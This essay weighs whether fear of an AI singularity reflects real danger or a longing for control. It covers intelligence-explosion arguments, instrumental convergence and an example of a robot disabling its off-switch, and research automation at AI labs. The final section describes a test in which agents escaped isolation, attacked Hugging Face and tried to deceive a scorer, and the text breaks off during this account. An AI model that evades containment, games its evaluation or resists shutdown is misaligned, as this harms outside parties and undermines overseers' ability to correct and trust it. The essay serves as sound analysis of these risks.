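# Fear of an AI singularity: a real risk or a wish to feel in control?

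## What people fear, and two explanations of the fear

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer predict or direct what follows. Writers on technology have discussed the idea since the 1950s, some with enthusiasm, but the popular version is mostly frightening. People disagree about why. One explanation is that the public has noticed a real danger. Another is that people dislike feeling powerless over a technology they did not choose and cannot steer, and express this as a fear of disobedient machines.

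In the popular story, engineers build a machine about as capable as a person. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again, and the process speeds up. This supposed mechanism is called an "intelligence explosion". It produces a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The superintelligence then stops obeying, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.

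People in the AI industry now describe similar scenarios. Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on social media in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he expected coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. He warned that humanity might lose control of the outcome, but thought a good outcome was possible if the industry changed course. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, connects older texts on the subject with recent events, including an attack by hundreds of AI agents on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models.

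### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on the theory of computing. They had talked about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. This is a single sentence in a long memoir, and it does not mention thinking machines. It is also unclear from the sentence which of the two men chose the word, though later writers credit von Neumann.

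Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made superhuman minds central to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Once such an intelligence drove progress, it would create even more intelligent successors in even less time, and he called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He named physical extinction as one possibility but did not think it was necessarily the worst. He also wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from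 twenty.

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. The popular story no longer includes the two in which the superhuman minds would belong to enhanced people: very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil set the date at 2045 and described much the same mechanism as Vinge. He wrote that machines would gain access to their own design and improve it in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced humans could no longer follow. But he expected humans to merge with the machines. The book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005, Kurzweil Library copy), calls the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", though the chapter is more hopeful than that. Kurzweil promises in it that people will live as long as they want, and he writes, "We will gain power over our fates."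 He does admit dangers. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he says that a more intelligent AI would protect people from a pathological one. Asked what happens if that AI is unfriendly too, he refers readers to a later chapter.

Vinge and Kurzweil started from a similar mechanism, but Vinge expected people to lose control, while Kurzweil expected them to gain more of it than they have ever had, provided they become part of the system that is improving.

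### Three claims in one story

The popular story combines three claims: that machines will surpass people, that this will happen suddenly, and that people will then lose control. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, restrain or stop it. The loss may be brief and local, as when a company needs a day to shut down one runaway program, or general and permanent. The second claim depends on the first, but otherwise each claim could be true without the others.

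Machines could surpass people gradually. Kurzweil expects "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope". He says the rate of progress will stay finite and will look like a rupture only to people who have not merged with the technology. But Vinge thought the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

Machines could also surpass people and remain under control. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, allowed for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge rejected this, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This analogy can't settle the question without a supporting argument.

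People could lose control without a superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, though this possibility gets the least attention in the popular version of the fear. Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* treats the alarm about superhuman machines as a distraction from the nearer problem that people are about to hand over control of their affairs "to artificial agents that can't think". Each step makes sense on its own, so no one ever decides to give up control.

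Separating these claims matters because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. If a program beats human experts on a test, that is some evidence about whether machines will surpass people, but little evidence about whether people could switch the program off. Showing that progress will be slow answers the claim about suddenness but does little to settle the claim about control, since a slow loss of control may be harder to notice. People's fears may also differ. Some may fear becoming second-rate, others having no time to react, and others that nobody will be able to stop the machine. The dispute about feelings of powerlessness most directly concerns the last of these fears.

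### Two meanings of control

Effective control is the ability to change what a system does or to stop it. Sense of control, which psychologists also call perceived control, is a person's feeling that they can influence events, whether or not they can. The two usually go together, but in a lift a person can have one without the other.

A passenger who presses the "close door" button in an American lift usually feels in control of the doors but isn't. A spokesman for the US lift industry told CNN that riders cannot use the button to make the doors close any faster. This is because the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires the doors to stay open long enough for a person on crutches or in a wheelchair to get in. They must stay fully open for at least three seconds, and a further rule adds time based on the distance from the call button to the lift, assuming a walking speed of 1.5 feet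 per second. Popular Science's *3 buttons that don't actually do anything* gives 6.67 seconds for a distance of ten feet. The doors then close by themselves, and the passenger who has been pressing the button sees the result they wanted.

Computers Are Bad's *the door close button* (2023), a detailed post on a personal blog, corrects the many articles that go further and call the button a fake. Firefighters need the button because the doors do not close automatically in fire-service mode. For ordinary passengers, it should work once the doors have been open for the legal minimum time, but installers tend to set the doors to close at that moment, so pressing it makes no difference. Hospitals are an exception because staff need longer to move beds. In two hospitals where the doors normally stayed open for about twenty seconds, the blogger pressed the button after about ten and the doors promptly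 closed, though the blogger admits that this is a small sample. According to Mental Floss, the button works in most British lifts that have one.

The same button therefore gives a firefighter effective control but most American passengers only a sense of control. Conversely, someone who has read that these buttons are dummies, and so doesn't press the working one in a hospital lift, has effective control without a sense of it.

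Ellen Langer, the Harvard psychologist who pioneered the concept of an "illusion of control", defends people who press lift buttons that do nothing. She told CNN that acting makes people feel in control, which feels better than being a bystander, and that pressing a button takes so little effort that little is lost if it doesn't work. Her argument is fair for lifts but would be a poor guide for a technology that could do serious harm, because people who wrongly believe they can stop a system have less reason to find out whether they can.

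### The risk explanation and the control explanation

According to the risk explanation, people fear the singularity because they have picked up signs of a real danger. They need not have studied the danger themselves. Someone who is worried because Meta's chief AI officer is worried has picked up a sign second-hand.

According to the control explanation, people fear the singularity because they want a sense of control and lack it. On this view, the fear starts with a feeling people already have when a few companies decide what a new technology will do and they have no say. The idea of machines that escape everybody's control fits that feeling.

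Evidence for one of these explanations does not count against the other, because what causes a belief and what supports it are different questions. Some writers come close to assuming that it does. An essay on the website of the Social Science Research Council compares warnings about AI with ancient prophecies of the end of the world and concludes from the similarity that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That conclusion does not follow. If a man thinks a lift's cable will break because he was once stuck in a lift as a child, his experience explains his fear, but someone would still have to inspect the cable to find out whether he is right.

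Berent (2020), a psychologist, is more careful in *The real reason we're afraid of robots*. She traces the story of an AI takeover to people's tendency to mistake their own fear of something for a threat from it. Her account differs from the control explanation but raises the same difficulty. She grants that it doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible, yet she calls such scenarios improbable and the fears irrational, and wants people to rein in those fears so that they can attend to more pressing problems with AI. Her account of the mind cannot establish that the scenarios are improbable, because that requires evidence about machines.

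The origin of a belief does affect whether its popularity counts as evidence. If people fear AI because they feel powerless, the fact that many are afraid is not evidence of danger. Nor is people's calm evidence of safety if it comes from feeling in charge.

Both explanations can be true of the same person, who may have good reasons for a fear and also hold it more strongly because they feel helpless. Each explanation can also fit different people. The two are unusually hard to tell apart here because the danger people fear is itself a loss of control. A woman who says she feels powerless over AI may be describing a mood, or she may have correctly noticed that neither she nor anyone she can vote for has much influence over it.

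Each explanation also has a weak spot. The risk explanation claims both that the fear responds to evidence and that the danger is real. Showing that people respond sensibly to the evidence would not prove that the danger is real, because the evidence could be misleading. The control explanation has trouble with the chapter in the Kurzweil Library, because a person who craves control could as easily embrace Kurzweil's promise of power over one's fate as dread a revolt of the machines. Anyone who holds this explanation has to say why the same wish leads some people to fear and others to hope.

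### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two explanations apart. Nobody has validated them as a psychological test, and no number of passes or failures decides which explanation is right. They concern only why people are afraid, not whether the danger is real.

| Test | If the risk explanation is right | If the control explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Source:** does the fear follow features of the machine or feelings of powerlessness in the person? | Fear rises with what the machine can do and how hard it is to stop | Fear rises with powerlessness, even when the machine stays the same |
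| **Evidence:** does the fear change when the evidence changes? | It grows with signs of danger and shrinks with good signs of safety | It changes little with evidence and more with how powerless the person feels |
| **Relief:** what calms the fear? | Only effective control | Token control as well |
| **Account:** can the person say how the harm would come about and what would change their mind? | Yes, at least in outline | The account is vague, and nothing would change their mind |

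Each test can be misread. In the source test, as just described, a person who feels powerless may be right, so a link between powerlessness and fear supports the control explanation less than it seems to. The link is stronger evidence if the powerlessness has nothing to do with AI, for example if people who feel powerless because of an illness or a bad landlord are also more afraid of AI.

The evidence test works only if the evidence reaches people and they believe it. A person who ignores a reassuring safety report from an AI company may be unwilling to accept any evidence, or may just distrust companies that report on themselves. A rise in fear after news of an accident fits both explanations, because the news gives people information about the machines and can also make them feel more helpless.

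Relief looks like the clearest of the four. Token control is anything that gives a sense of control without effective control, like the lift button. It clearly supports the control explanation only where it still calms people who know that it is token, or who could easily find out and do not care to, because then the feeling would seem to be what they wanted. Other people may be calm because they think it works. A heating contractor told CNN that, as a trainee, he was once sent to calibrate an office thermostat that was not connected to anything and was there to quiet a constant complainer. When he asked about it, his colleagues panicked and wanted to know whether he had told the occupant. They evidently expected the comfort to end if the occupant found out. If they were right, the occupant wanted a warmer or cooler office and believed that the dial provided it.

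The account test is probably the weakest. Most people cannot explain how a nuclear reactor fails, but their caution about reactors is not irrational, because they rely on others who can explain it. A fluent person can also come up with a mechanism afterwards for a fear that came from somewhere else. Still, an account is more useful if it gives others something to check. Vinge gave a mechanism and a date, saying that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware stop improving at its old pace, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it going, and nothing would ever "wake up".

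## The argument that machines could escape human control

The mechanism behind Vinge's singularity comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. Good (1966) described it in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper mostly about memory, meaning and networks of nerve cells.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough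 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of this follows from the definition. If people at their best managed to build the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to build something better still, unless the first machine is already close to the best possible. But that is only one step. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but it has a harder job because it has to improve on a better machine. The argument needs the extra ability to outweigh the extra difficulty again and again, and the paragraph gives no reason why it should. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the word "unquestionably" for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They write that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if one part of the process slows down the rest.

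The paragraph also assumes that somebody can build the first machine, and it mentions control only in a proviso at the end. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits this proviso, ending the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not writing a warning.

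Good's loop can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop doesn't require a single program rewriting its own code, which is how retellings often picture it. This makes the loop easier to start and harder to recognise. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two camps that look at the same AI-assisted research and disagree about whether it is the beginning of Good's loop or a change about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

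### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), broke the argument into stages and defended each one separately. He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. His equivalence premise is that there will be AI. His extension premise is that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and his amplification premise is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war, a ban or a shortage of resources prevents it. "Soon" means within decades, and the whole chain may take centuries, so Chalmers was not defending Vinge's dates.

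He gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to get the same behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too.

The extension premise depends on how people reach AI. If they use a method they can push further, such as a learning program that improves with more data and computing power, it should soon take them past the human level. Copying a brain might not, because someone could copy a brain perfectly without knowing how to improve it.

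The amplification premise is Good's loop. Chalmers stated the assumption that Good had left out, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is ten per cent more capable than the one before, the newest machine after 25 generations is almost eleven times as capable as the first. Whether this counts as an explosion depends on how long a generation takes. The same growth would take 25 years at one generation a year and about two years at one a month.

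In a reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers (2012) still claimed only that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific defeating conditions hold. This claim is much milder than the popular story. It also makes the argument easier to test, because a critic can say which premise fails or which defeating condition is likely. Most critics have attacked the amplification premise.

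### The return on intelligence

A small model shows what is at stake in that premise. Let I stand for the ability of AI systems, and suppose that those systems do all the research that improves them. Then

dI/dt = k·I^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which ability grows. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent p is the return on intelligence, or how much faster research goes when the researchers are more able. Doubling I multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p, so the speed doubles if p is 1, rises by only 41 per cent if p is 0.5, and nearly triples if p is 1.5.

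With k = 0.1 a year and a starting ability of 1, ability after t years is (1 + t/20)² for p = 0.5, e^(t/10) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/20)² for p = 1.5.

| Years | Ability if p = 0.5 | Ability if p = 1 | Ability if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Machines improve themselves in all three columns, so self-improvement alone does not cause an explosion. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes about eight years and the second almost twelve. With p = 1, every doubling takes just under seven years. With p = 1.5, the first takes just under six years, the second just over four and the third just under three. The later doublings keep getting shorter, and all of them happen within the twenty years.

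No real quantity becomes infinite. AI systems run on a finite number of chips of limited speed, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. In a well-known example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which appeared a month before that date, notes that the world population remains finite.

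The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects a true infinity. He reads the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before the date when the equation reaches it. The equation can still describe the years before then, just as exponential growth accurately describes a colony of bacteria until the food runs out. The existence of a limit would give people little comfort if it lies far above the human level.

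In the model, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below 1, which would be hard to tell in time. After five years the fastest of the three systems is only 14 per cent ahead of the slowest, and nobody can measure the ability of AI systems that precisely.

In the equation, every improvement feeds back at once, but Ord points out that somebody has to build and train the next system first. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that, however large each improvement is, ability cannot reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A very fast phase would therefore probably end when developers could no longer shorten the cycle. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, so ruling out infinite ability does not rule out an explosion.

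### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". In terms of the model, its defenders take for granted that p is high enough. Thorstad points out that good ideas usually become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that it took about eighteen times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their traditional pace as it had in the early 1970s. Machine researchers would also pick the easy ideas first, leaving the harder ones for later.

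Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly, while the remaining tenth went at its old speed. The project would run ten times as fast, and more intelligence in the automated part would not speed it up further.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made similar objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each gain in ability is half the size of the previous one, a system that first improves by 50 per cent will keep improving forever but never reach twice its original ability. He also thinks that believers in the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. Like Vinge before him, he doubts that speed alone is enough, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still think like a dog.

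The usual reply to the point about harder ideas is that research effort can grow too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work done grows even faster. Chips kept improving for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. In Good's loop, research effort grows automatically, since better software means more and better machine researchers on the same chips.

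*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) is the fullest attempt to weigh the evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper uses a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. Under full automation, a doubling in quality also doubles the effective workforce, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. This r is not the exponent p in the equation above, but if either is above 1, so is the other.

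In historical data from three areas of AI research, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. This is evidence against Thorstad's view, but it is not strong, because the 90 per cent range reaches below 1 in two of the three areas. Developers also used far more computing power each year over the period studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

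Walsh's objection about the dog is harder to answer with these numbers. The models mostly treat progress as an increase in the number of researchers, or something equivalent. Ord remarks that a model in which software only becomes more efficient describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, but they see this as a reason why estimates of r could be too low, because better systems would add more than the head count suggests. That is fair if the systems get cleverer, but Walsh's objection stands if they only become cheaper and faster.

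The evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If these experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the little data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments must grow this way. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought expects workarounds, because better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past. Training a large model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

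Thorstad is right that Good and Chalmers did not establish the growth on which their arguments depend. His case that this growth won't happen is weaker, because it relies on fields such as chip-making, in which the product does not do the research.

### Two estimates from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the loop is already strong enough to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress continues to speed up even if nobody adds more researchers or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

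On their figures, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about seven points to the index. To keep the acceleration going, those seven points must roughly triple the research effort in the next round, so each point must increase effective research by about 15 per cent.

They then looked at what happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, a period in which the index rose by 16 points. At the start of this period, studies could not show clearly that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's own staff reported that it made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an exaggeration, but even a true fourfold gain comes to only about 9 per cent per index point. Reaching the threshold over the whole period would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

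But the 9 per cent is an average, and the authors believe the effect has been growing. If all of a fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the return over those points would have been about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. There is no sign that this happened, and the fourfold figure is doubtful anyway. Still, an average below the threshold is weak evidence about the next few models, and the authors do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

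They also doubt that an acceleration would spread evenly. AI might improve very quickly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slowly at work that needs judgement. Some parts of AI research also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Because of such limits, a period of very rapid progress might be brief.

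Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, but say that newer systems are probably approaching it, citing company reports that AI does a growing share of the research. They then consider what would happen if AI did all the research. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce) a day. In one test, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks that were allowed to last up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they widen to between 2 million and 200 million to allow for a large error in either direction. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, which may not be true.

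The paper's most quoted figure is that a year's progress at today's pace could take five weeks. It comes from the same kind of equation as the one above, with an exponent of 1.39, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. With that exponent, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The first doubling takes four and a half months, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

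One of the numbers behind this exponent looks odd because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Ord's version of the model assumes they make progress less than twice as fast, because researchers get in one another's way. If twice as many researchers make progress exactly twice as fast, and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years instead of one and a half. It matters much more whether AI does all the research, r stays above 1 and no bottleneck appears, and the authors state all three assumptions.

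The September papers therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. One estimates that the loop is currently too weak. The other describes what could follow if it became strong enough, and suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report data on the loop to them and to outside auditors. Neither paper supports Good's "unquestionably" or the claim that the explosion is only a story.

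### From being surpassed to losing control

Superior intelligence alone does not show that people would lose control. The best chess programs have been far stronger than any human player for many years, yet anyone running one can close it. Most people who employ a tax adviser know less about tax than the adviser does, but they can still dismiss him. Vinge's remark about humans and rabbits overlooks this difference between being more intelligent and being beyond control. The argument needs further premises about what the machine would aim at, what it would do to achieve those aims, and whether people would notice and correct it in time.

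The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A goal here means the result that a system's choices steer towards, whether or not the system feels anything about it. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. Some philosophers reply that such an intelligent mind would come to see what is worth doing. But a system could understand what people value without acting on it, just as a confidence trickster can understand a victim's wishes without serving them.

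The thesis is only about what is possible, not what is likely, so the argument also needs a reason to think that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. The usual reason is that developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour rather than writing goals into them, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An assistant rewarded when customers say they are satisfied might learn to solve their problems, or it might learn to flatter them. The difference would show only in cases where flattering a customer and solving the problem require different responses.

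The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a machine with a seemingly harmless goal could be dangerous. He imagined a robot built only to play good chess. Without careful precautions, he wrote, it would resist attempts to switch it off and would acquire resources without regard for other people's safety, because it couldn't win games while switched off and would win more with extra computing power. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that staying in operation, keeping its present goals and gaining resources would help a machine achieve almost any final goal. Writers on the subject call this instrumental convergence.

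The argument applies to systems that plan ahead, account for the possibility of being switched off, and have some means of preventing it. An ordinary chess program doesn't meet these conditions, so it doesn't raise this concern. The concern grows as developers build agents that work alone for long periods with access to other computers.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not co-write the September paper, thinks this line of thought projects human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals for whom dominance was an advantage. They argued that intelligence doesn't create this drive, so machines, which did not evolve that way, will not have it unless somebody builds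 it in.

This is a convincing answer to films about vengeful robots, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, because his robot has no wish to dominate either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this objection with LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook the same year, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

Made-up numbers can illustrate his reply. The robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone, or 1 minus a penalty for the effort if it disables the switch first. A robot that picks the higher expected score will disable the switch whenever the penalty is less than 0.1, even though survival is not part of its goal.

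LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without safeguards. In the example, the designers could subtract 0.5 for tampering with the switch. Tampering would then be worth at most 0.5, and the robot would leave the switch alone. This works, but the penalty covers only what the designers thought of as tampering. A robot that takes a route on which nobody can reach it, or tells its owner that the switch is broken, avoids being stopped without touching the switch. The designers of a coffee robot will find such loopholes one by one and close them, but Russell is concerned about a system that finds loopholes faster than its designers do.

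LeCun expects people to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, through long refinement. That is reasonable only if people can keep correcting AI after it fails. Engineers could take a failed engine apart, whereas an AI that escaped human control might prevent people from examining it and might help design its successor.

### Noticing and correcting in time

The intelligence explosion matters most for this last premise. Even if a machine had the wrong goal and good reasons to resist correction, people might still catch the fault early and retrain it. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why a fast loop would make this harder. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a problem and slowly lose the expertise to recognise one. Using AI systems to monitor other AI systems might help, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. A faulty system could also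 pass its faults to systems it helps build, or escape the environment meant to contain it, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

Faster progress would make these problems worse. If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, a six-month safety review would span five years of progress at the current pace, and the system under review would be long out of date by the end.

The same authors name some things that could help. AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give people time to learn from smaller failures. AI systems could also speed up safety research. Ord, however, expects that self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, though no one has measured this. Chalmers did not assume that superintelligence would lead to a bad outcome, and *The singularity* (2010)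 also examines which constraints on AI design could make a good outcome more likely.

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion, by handing over one decision after another to machines, but the slower pace would give them repeated chances to correct mistakes. A laboratory that finds a fault in one model today can usually fix it before training the next. Correcting the fault would be much harder if the faulty model had already designed its successor, and the successor had designed the model that checks for faults.

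## What AI systems have been observed to do

By autumn 2026, there was evidence that AI systems do a large part of AI research and sometimes act outside their instructions. Most of the evidence about their role in research comes from the companies that build them.

### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI system, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" refers to AL4 on an automation scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction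 while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The AI-led share of work rose quickly. Mint reported that it was under 1 per cent in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1 per cent in March.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else went at its old pace, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The index can't show whether the real effect is larger or smaller than this. It could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because AI-led work still takes time and people have to check it.

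Eleven days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts the agents' running time whether or not their work succeeds.

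OpenAI reports that more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of the researchers' time.

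Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Anthropic describes this weakness as what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

Both companies are measuring themselves. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.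 It also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

It is hard to guess which way such measurements will err, because a company raising money has a reason to make its AI look productive and a company worried about regulators has a reason to make it look tame. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). For now, the figures are decent evidence that AI does a large and growing part of AI research while people choose what to research. They are poor evidence of how much faster the research goes, and the feedback model in the previous section depends on that speedup.

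### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence about control is more detailed. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both independent organisations, published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and on the messages the agents sent one another.

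The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have, to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

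About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because nobody could break into the target through the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help on an internal service that agents used to download software. Other agents answered, and within three hours 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

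The agents divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Others took part in experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a scorer would check this, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

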